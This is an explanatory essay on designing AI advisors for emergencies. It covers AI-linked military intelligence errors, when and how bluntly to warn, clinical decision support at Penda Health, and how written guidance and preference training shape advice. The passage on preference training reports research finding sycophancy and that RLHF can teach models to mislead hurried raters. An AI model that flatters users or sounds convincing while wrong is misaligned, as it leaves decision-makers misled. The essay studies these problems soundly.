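Even an honest statement of doubt is useless if it doesn't reach the person who decides. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story published in September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

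*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes CNN's four sources as anonymous. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked further into the intelligence report and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of AI. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", although nobody can know how China would have responded.

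Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The system reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for such reports, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

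CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials discovered the error. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, misread the manifest or repeated a mistake from another source. It may also have expressed doubts that the analyst, or the AI that wrote the report, left out.

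Whatever went wrong, the officers planning the operation needed to know that a chatbot had inferred the cargo from the manifest. Reading that takes about three seconds, and the reader then knows what to check. A percentage might have helped less, because a system that misidentifies the cargo can also be wrong about how sure it should be. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in data while seeing less of its source.

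In this case, officials had time to investigate. A warship's captain with 30 seconds to judge an approaching aircraft would have to rely on whatever information came with the report.

### The Minab school strike

Old data can be as dangerous as a mistaken inference. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, although the head of US Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its investigation.

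The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reporting that the US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In 2019, an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery used was seven years old. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

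The role of AI is disputed. The US planned its strikes using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which compares public information with military databases to identify potential targets (Defense One, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told the New York Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Semafor's sources also blame people. Both accounts could be true, since Maven could have recommended the site because people had left an outdated label in the database.

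The speed of the campaign made such a label harder to catch. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Even with many reviewers working at once, that pace leaves little time to find out where each label came from.

An advisor's stated confidence may not account for this kind of error at all. Suppose a system interprets database records correctly 98 percent of the time and reports 98 percent confidence, but 5 percent of sites change their use each year. After seven years, the chance that a site is still used as recorded is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. The chance that the system's conclusion is right is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69 percent. With a one-year-old record, it would be 93 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the age of the data can matter more than the system's confidence in interpreting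 it.

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report on changes made after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a potential target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Keating says the upgrades are designed to make it do this before it gives a recommendation. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets and added more public information.

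These changes address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the official databases. If it rechecks a label only against the record the label came from, it will repeat any mistake in that record. A current satellite image or a public map provides independent evidence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing military tasks.

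In both the Minab and ship cases, an analyst early in the process had information that could have raised doubts. One had noticed that the building was changing, and the other knew that a chatbot had helped identify the cargo. Software can preserve such information by attaching the source and date to each important fact and keeping them in later summaries. "Naval site, from a seven-year-old image" takes only a second longer to read than "naval site".

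### A flag someone can use

A flag such as "low confidence" gives a hurried person a reason to worry but no idea what to do. A useful flag identifies the doubtful fact, what depends on it and the fastest way to check it. The table shows what such flags might have contained in the two military cases and the invented reactor emergency.

| Case | Doubtful fact | What depends on it | Fastest check |
|---|---|---|---|
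| Reactor | The temperature comes from one sensor | Whether to quench | Read the second thermometer |
| Chinese ship | A chatbot inferred the cargo from the manifest | Whether to board | Ask the analyst for the manifest entry |
| Minab | The military label rests on a seven-year-old image | Whether the site is a military target | Look at a current image |

For the reactor, the advisor could display: "One sensor. If it is wrong, quenching ruins a good batch. Check the second thermometer." This message takes about four seconds to read. Suppose the sensor has a 30 percent chance of being faulty, and quenching a healthy reactor would lose 100 points. A check that always reveals a faulty sensor would save 30 points on average. If reading the message and checking the thermometer takes ten seconds in total, it is worthwhile as long as each second of delay loses less than 3 points.

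Most advice depends on several uncertain facts, so the advisor should flag the one most likely to change the action if checked in the time available. If there is no time to check any of them, it should still name the doubtful fact and recommend the action that does the least harm if that fact is wrong: "Only one sensor, no time to confirm. Stop the feed."

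## When to speak, when to wait and when to buy time

Good advice can fail because it comes at the wrong moment. An advisor that speaks before someone has looked at the problem may anchor them to its answer, while one that waits until they have decided may leave them too little time to reconsider. An advisor can also interrupt so often that people stop listening. When there is too little time to make a good decision, the best advice may be a way to get more time.

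### Before or after the person's own judgement

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. One common method makes them commit to their own answer before they see the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested the drawbacks of this when people are in a hurry.

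Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation from the start. Others saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. On-screen timers showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds for each alien and 20 more for reconsidering, but participants could take longer.

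In the first experiment, 159 people worked in alternating five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase over-reliance, but the design may have hidden an effect, because people who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. The second experiment therefore gave 316 people either timers throughout or no timers. In the table, a second-best medicine counts as half right, and poor advice includes second-best and wrong recommendations.

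| When advice came | Timers | Score | Time per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 66% | 86 seconds | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| No advice | Yes | 51% | 44 seconds | – |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster but followed much more of the poor advice. The two groups still scored about the same, perhaps partly because second-best medicines earned half a point.

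Whether those 14 seconds are worth spending depends on how many other decisions are waiting. At these averages, someone with 20 minutes and a long queue of aliens would treat about 29 aliens and earn about 22 points if the advice came first, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points if it came second. Someone facing a single decision they can't undo might prefer to answer before seeing the advice, since they would be less likely to adopt the advisor's mistake. But these results don't show that answering first makes the final decision more accurate.

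Asking for a first judgement may help some people more than others. Participants who often followed poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues found that, in a group given a random mixture of the two kinds of help, these participants scored about 55 percent on hard timed puzzles when the advice came first and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The other participants did about as well either way and were faster when the advice came first. An advisor could learn a user's habits during training and ask for a first judgement only when it is likely to help. However, the researchers found this pattern by exploring their data and did not test an advisor that used it.

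### Time to change one's mind

People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion also need time afterwards to weigh it. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time people had to form a first answer and to weigh an AI's suggestion, using tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. People who had more time to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it, although they tended to keep their first answers. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

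Haste can therefore cause opposite errors, depending on whether the AI or the person answers first. When the AI answered first, hurried people in the alien experiment followed poor advice more often. If people have already answered before they see the advice, haste makes them more likely to keep their own answer, which is under-reliance if the advice was right.

The main danger of cognitive forcing in a crisis is that the advice may come too late to use. Suppose the chemical plant operator has 20 seconds and spends 15 of them deciding to quench the reactor. If the advisor then says, "Coolant flow is normal," the operator has five seconds to take this in, give up the plan and choose another. The advisor should have said it at the start. Asking for a first judgement makes sense only if enough time will remain to revise it.

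One form of cognitive forcing adds no delay because it uses time the advisor already needs. If an advisor takes five seconds to analyse the readings, the operator can spend those seconds looking at them too. The wait may also affect how people value the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a language model that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and useful than those who waited longer. Many thought a longer delay meant the model was deliberating.

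These were office tasks, and the ratings don't show whether people would follow fast advice less often in an emergency. Even if they would, adding a pause to make the advisor seem more careful would waste the user's time and mislead them. It would be better to show users in training that the fast answers are reliable, if they are.

### Ten minutes or thirty

In a longer emergency, people may have to read a lot before they can decide. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people the role of a city councillor. A company that had contaminated the city's water was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

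They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot that had access to all the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third or all of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of how trustworthy the documents were.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
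| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best when they had 10 minutes and worst when they had 30. This reversal was statistically significant overall. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than no access. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between the four groups' scores was significant on its own.

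In the 10-minute version, people with late access had the chatbot for just over three minutes, while they were trying to finish their essays. Thirty-eight percent of them described being unable to use it effectively. The late-access group scored lower on average than people with no chatbot, though this difference could be due to chance.

With 30 minutes, early access to the chatbot seems to have limited what people worked out for themselves. Compared with the 10-minute groups, people without early access produced about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people with early access produced almost no more. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered significantly less of the documents than those without it. That could matter to an executive who must answer questions about the decision an hour later.

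When participants had plenty of time, late access to the chatbot made their essays significantly less one-sided than those of people with no chatbot, without reducing the number of arguments. Several participants who had argued only against the settlement used the chatbot to find points in its favour.

An executive with ten minutes should therefore probably start with the advisor's summary. With half an hour or more, they could read the main documents first and then ask what they have missed. The experiment doesn't show which choice is safer when the advisor is wrong, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. They scored people on how well they argued, because the settlement had no correct answer.

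### Advice on request or only on disagreement

An advisor can also wait until someone asks for help or makes a choice that differs from its recommendation. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with advice that appeared by default. Participants judged, without time pressure, whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time.

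In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so for about 27 percent of the pairs, apparently when they were unsure, and then tended to follow the answer. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its corrections. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer appeared by default.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but had to ask to see its similarity score for each pair of faces. They asked for the score on about 13 percent of pairs, and on those pairs they were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for an answer when they are undecided and for supporting detail when they already doubt the answer.

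In an emergency, advice on request doesn't reach people who are confident and wrong, because they don't ask for it. Advice on disagreement addresses this. In a third experiment, 86 people gave a first answer and saw the AI's only if it was different. The published percentages imply that their first answers were right about 88 percent of the time and that the AI's answer appeared in about 15 percent of cases.

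People switched to the AI's answer 59 percent of the time when it was right to disagree and 16 percent of the time when it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad fairly well, but they still rejected 41 percent of the corrections they needed. Their final accuracy was 93.2 percent, not significantly different from their accuracy with default advice, and they had far fewer messages to read.

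The weakness of this method is that the advisor stays silent when it makes the same mistake as the person. This happened in 1.9 percent of cases, and people may take the silence as confirmation.

In an emergency, the advisor can often tell what someone has decided without asking. For example, an engineer types a command or a surgeon names a drug aloud. If a few seconds remain before the action takes effect, the advisor can use them to object, and it can stay silent when it agrees so that the person loses no time.

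### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many alarms that need no action start to ignore all alarms, including the real ones. This is called alarm fatigue, and even an accurate detector can cause it if the danger is rare.

Suppose an advisor checks a plant every minute, catches 99 percent of dangerous faults, and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the safe minutes, or about 14 times a day. If a dangerous fault occurs once a month, the operator hears about 430 false alarms for each real one. Ignoring an alarm would be the right response more than 99 percent of the time. The Copenhagen dispatchers had a much better reason to listen, because about 82 percent of their alerts were false.

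Each false alarm causes delay and makes staff less likely to act on the next alarm. Suppose an advisor gives 50 warnings in a shift, of which 5 are right, and staff act on 30 percent of them, so it prevents 1.5 mistakes on average. If a stricter threshold reduces this to 8 warnings, of which 4 are right, and staff act on 80 percent of them, the advisor prevents 3.2 mistakes on average, even though it detects one fewer.

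The timing of an alarm matters too. Airliners suppress many minor warnings during take-off because they could distract pilots who have only seconds to decide whether to stop.

### An assistant that mostly stays in the background

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an assistant called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. These are primary care clinics, not trauma rooms, but the staff are busy. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

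AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check the notes each time a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record. It responds at one of three levels:

| Level | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick, meaning no concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | A bell, meaning a moderate concern | Open it or ignore it |
| Red | A box that interrupts, meaning a possible danger to the patient | Acknowledge it, then change the decision or leave it |

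Penda's staff arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. When the new version showed nothing when there were no concerns, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so the designers added the green tick. Red boxes about incomplete patient histories appeared too often, so the designers made that threshold less strict.

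The designers first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. They moved the check earlier and chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was of little use. They eventually got the average response time below three seconds.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. About half of the clinicians had the assistant. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the assistant made 32 percent fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

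Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About a week later, 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse the results.

The warnings did little until managers got clinicians to use them. In the comparison group, the assistant ran invisibly, so Korom and colleagues could count the red warnings it would have given. At first, between 35 and 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. The clinics then appointed staff to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how they compared with others. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40 percent in the comparison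 group.

In the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the assistant had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red warnings did not appear reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

The median visit also took longer with the assistant (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), and the difference was largest in visits where it ran many checks. The extra three minutes may be worthwhile in a clinic, but a trauma team doesn't have them.

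The green tick could also mislead people. The physicians found errors in about 20 percent of visits where the assistant's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and in about 34 percent where its final rating of the treatment was green. The error rates were much higher after red warnings, at 46 and 68 percent, so the colours were informative. But a clinician could easily take a green tick to mean that there was no problem, when the assistant had only failed to find one. An advisor needs to show users that it is working, and they need to know how often it misses errors.

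In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of a nearly identical version, covering 9,691 patients who visited 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the assistant lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the uncertainty range included no effect and a small increase. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public.

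The trial gives the best evidence of what clinicians do with such warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5 percent fully, 57.3 percent partly and 23.2 percent not at all. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Agweyu and colleagues offered no incentives for using the assistant, which may help explain how they responded.

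Most of these warnings were sound, so false alarms can't be the whole explanation. Clinicians may have seen too many warnings, disagreed with them or lacked the time or equipment to follow every recommendation. At the start of the earlier study, the first check of at least one part of the record was red in 45 percent of visits, which is a lot of interruptions even if the assistant is usually right.

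### Holding actions

Sometimes nobody can make a good decision in the time available, with or without advice. A holding action, such as stopping the reactor's feed, can then help more than a better diagnosis.

Engineers who run large computer systems have made this a rule. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's book on how it keeps its services running, advises engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the cause. They might send users to data centres that still work, turn away some requests so the rest succeed, or switch off less important features. If a fault is corrupting data, they may freeze the whole system, because users can recover more easily from an hour without service than from the permanent loss of their files. The engineers should save the logs as they go so that they can find the cause later.

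This works because many faults have the same remedy. The book says that changes to a running system cause about 70 percent of outages. An advisor that sees a software update go out at 14:02 and errors begin at 14:04 can recommend reversing the update before anyone knows what is wrong with it. If the errors stop, the engineers have restored the service and learned where to look for the fault.

We can estimate when a holding action is worthwhile. Suppose an engineer has a 70 percent chance of choosing the right permanent fix now and a 95 percent chance with another half hour, and a wrong fix loses 100 points. A holding action that is certain to gain the half hour saves 25 points on average, so it is worth taking if the action itself loses fewer than 25. If it works only 80 percent of the time, and the engineer has to choose at once when it fails, it saves 20 points on average, and the limit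 drops to 20.

Buying time is useful only if the extra time improves the decision. If the missing information won't arrive for a day, a half-hour delay only makes things worse. People may also keep buying time to avoid a hard choice. The advisor can guard against this by saying what the time is for: "Reverse the update. Then use the next 20 minutes to check the payment records."

Some actions only look reversible. Reversing an update can fail if the new version has already changed the format of the stored data. Switching to a backup database can lose the latest orders. Turning off a hacked computer stops the attack on that machine but erases the evidence in its memory, so security staff often disconnect it from the network and leave it on. Because nobody can work all this out in the middle of an outage, engineers should test their holding actions beforehand and give the advisor a list of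 the safe ones and the conditions that would make each unsafe.

### Deadlines that someone made up

In a corporate emergency, the person who sets the deadline may benefit from haste. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the head of a British energy company got a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary within an hour. He paid, and grew suspicious only when he was asked for a second payment. The company's insurer believed that criminals had used AI to imitate the boss's voice.

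An advisor should first ask where a deadline comes from. One that accepted the executive's one-hour limit would have made matters worse by helping him pay on time. The reactor's deadline follows from its temperature, which the operator can check on a second thermometer, but the executive had only the caller's word for his. The advisor could have said, "Only the caller says this is urgent. Ring your boss on the number in the company directory before you pay." The number must come from the directory because a fraudster would confirm the request on any number they supplied.

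If only 1 percent of such requests are fraudulent and a phone call exposes the fraud, calling saves an average of €2,200 per request. A genuine supplier would hardly notice the five-minute delay. The call also buys time, and the executive can still pay afterwards. Once the money is sent, the executive probably can't get it back.

Some checks take only seconds. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that someone imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, had called another Ferrari executive about a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

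Honest people also set deadlines that they could move. During an outage, a manager may insist on a fix by noon because the company promised customers that time. If the only safe repair takes until two o'clock, the advisor can point out that the company could announce a new time. But the advisor should not question every deadline. A trauma surgeon doesn't need an advisor to ask whether the bleeding is urgent. A deadline is worth questioning when it rests on someone's word, the action is hard to undo and a check would take little of the remaining time.

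### How bluntly to object

An advisor that thinks someone is about to make a serious mistake must say so clearly in very few words. Hints can fail badly, as they did on Air Florida Flight 90, which took off from Washington in a snowstorm on 13 January 1982. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. During the take-off run, the co-pilot noticed that the readings looked wrong and said, "that's not right." The captain answered that it was. The co-pilot said he didn't think so, then added, "maybe it is." The captain continued the take-off, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing seventy-eight people.

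The co-pilot had been correct, but he never said what the captain should do. Airlines now train crews to object in increasingly direct steps. The former airline captain Robert Besco proposed one version in the 1990s, called PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The examples in this table are invented.

| Step | Co-pilot to captain | Advisor to an engineer during an outage |
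|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Have you seen our speed?" | "Is the backup database up to date?" |
| Alert | "We're getting too slow." | "The backup is 40 minutes old." |
| Challenge | "Add power now or we'll stall." | "Don't switch. You'll lose 40 minutes of orders." |
| Emergency | Takes the controls | Alerts the head of the response team |

An advisor cannot act, so its last step has to be different. It can tell someone else with authority, or the software can require a second person to confirm the command. The organisation should decide beforehand which actions justify either measure.

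The time left determines whether the advisor should start with a question or a challenge. Suppose each objection and reply takes five seconds, and the person needs ten seconds to change course. With 30 seconds left, the advisor has time for four objections and can start with a question. With 15 seconds left, it has time for only one, which should be a challenge. A question such as "Is the backup up to date?" would use up that one chance and might sound like a routine check.

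A blunt objection can still admit doubt: "Don't switch yet. The backup may be 40 minutes old." How direct the advisor is should depend on how likely the mistake is and how much harm it would do. An advisor that challenges people over trivial matters will soon cause alarm fatigue, and people may then ignore its important warnings.

If the engineer replies, "I know, we're accepting the loss," the advisor should stop objecting. The engineer understands the risk and has decided, so another warning would only take up time. The advisor can then help by reporting which orders will be missing. It should object again only if it learns something the engineer didn't know when deciding, for example, that the backup is six hours old instead of 40 minutes.

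## How the behaviour could be trained

Developers shape a language model's advice mainly by writing down how they want it to behave and by training it with rewards for some answers over others. Guidance published by Anthropic and OpenAI covers honesty and the user's right to decide, but mostly as general principles. Training on people's preferences may teach a model to write answers far too long for an emergency.

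### Written guidance

Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to create example data and rank answers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview. If an engineer wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the engineer's way. The document also asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which rules out deliberate exaggeration even where it would improve people's decisions.

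The constitution allows short answers. It counts needless caveats and vague, cautious replies as failures, and it lets Claude leave out information that isn't helpful enough to include. But Claude must not mislead people through selective emphasis, and that rule is hard to apply to a seven-word message. "142 degrees and rising" would be misleading if the advisor knew that a second thermometer read 120.

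The guidance on emergencies seems to be written for the general public. A rule quoted in *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* requires Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. That helps a caller whose husband has collapsed, but not the paramedic treating him. In another passage, Askell and Carlsmith imagine a user who must fix some code or lose their job. They suggest that Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, but an engineer with one minute left would probably prefer just the fix.

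OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about their uncertainty and to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

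Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how far a model may go in guessing what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. A pilot with five seconds to decide can't think more deliberately, so the advisor can offer only the missing fact or consequence. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Advising someone who has no time to reflect is one of those cases.

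OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This order may not hold in an emergency, when giving no answer could do more harm than giving a wrong one. Stopping the reactor's feed because of a faulty sensor loses a little production, while giving no answer when the pump really has failed could lead to a release of vapour.

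Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules from the new Model Spec, so a developer who builds an emergency advisor will probably have to decide how long its messages should be. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

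A developer could add a specific rule, such as "If the user has under ten seconds, give one action and one reason in eight words or fewer." Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they think rules make most sense when mistakes are so harmful that people must be able to predict and check what the model does. Many emergencies fit that description. They also warn that training Claude in a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. A model trained to give curt orders might become curt with everyone. To prevent this, the training should include the reason for the rule and examples of unhurried users who get full explanations.

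### Why preference training may teach the wrong thing

In ordinary preference training, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then reward the first model for answers that the second one rates highly. The raters usually make their comparisons without the time pressure of an emergency.

Researchers have found three biases in this process that could harm an emergency advisor. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

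Length may be the worst of the three when time is short. The next table uses invented figures for four messages to the chemical plant operator. The right action earns 100 points, minus any loss from delay, and a wrong action earns nothing.

| Message | Reading time | Operator acts correctly | Value with no time pressure | Value if each second loses 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 40% | 40 | 40 |
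| "Stop the feed." | 1 second | 75% | 75 | 73 |
| "Stop the feed: 142 degrees and rising." | 2 seconds | 80% | 80 | 75 |
| An explanation of 100 words | 25 seconds | 90% | 90 | 23 |

A rater who isn't in a hurry would be right to prefer the long explanation, because it leads to the best decisions when time doesn't matter. But it is worse than no message at all for the operator, who has to decide quickly. A model trained on thousands of such ratings would learn to write long explanations even in emergencies.

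Hurrying the raters, the obvious solution, can train a model to sound convincing even when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Preference training made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming.

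Hurried raters would favour brief answers, but also answers that merely sound right. A hurried person's actions after reading a message are a better guide to its quality than their opinion of it, as long as someone can find out how the decision turned out.

### Rewarding useful and honest confidence

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) takes a step in this direction by rewarding a model for text that helps a reader make accurate forecasts. The model writes a passage about a topic, including statements of how sure it is. A reader then uses the passage to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is essentially the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

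Suppose pump failure is 70 percent likely. The average reward is −0.61 if the passage leads the reader to forecast 70 percent, but −0.93 if it leads the reader to forecast 95 percent, because the reader is then badly wrong in the 30 percent of cases without pump failure. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by conveying its real uncertainty.

Asking people to read every passage during training would be too slow, so Band and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for them. The network extracts the possible answers from a passage, gives each a probability and gives all other answers zero. To stop the model being trained from exploiting the network's mistakes, they also penalised it for moving too far from its original way of writing. Both simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from the trained model's passages than from those of models trained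 only to be factual, with similar accuracy. However, these readers could take in the whole passage and only had to make a forecast, while an operator may read six words and has to choose an action.

Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), train a model to state a confidence in its own answer. Models trained on maths or factual questions often get 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as something the model knows. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

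reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model should state its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. The penalty alone would not be enough, since a model could avoid it by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

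Damani and colleagues report much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on. However, the calibration error on those questions often remained high, and models could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. This is a serious limitation for emergencies, because many will be unlike anything in the training data.

### Learning when to help and in what form

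Both methods improve what the model writes. Three others leave the advice largely as it is and learn whether to show it, or in what form. They come from *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), and *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2024). Bhatt and colleagues call their system Modiste.

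| Method | What it uses | What it rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noti and Chen | The case, the person's first answer and data on how people respond to advice | A more accurate final answer | Better decisions than with fixed rules for when to advise |
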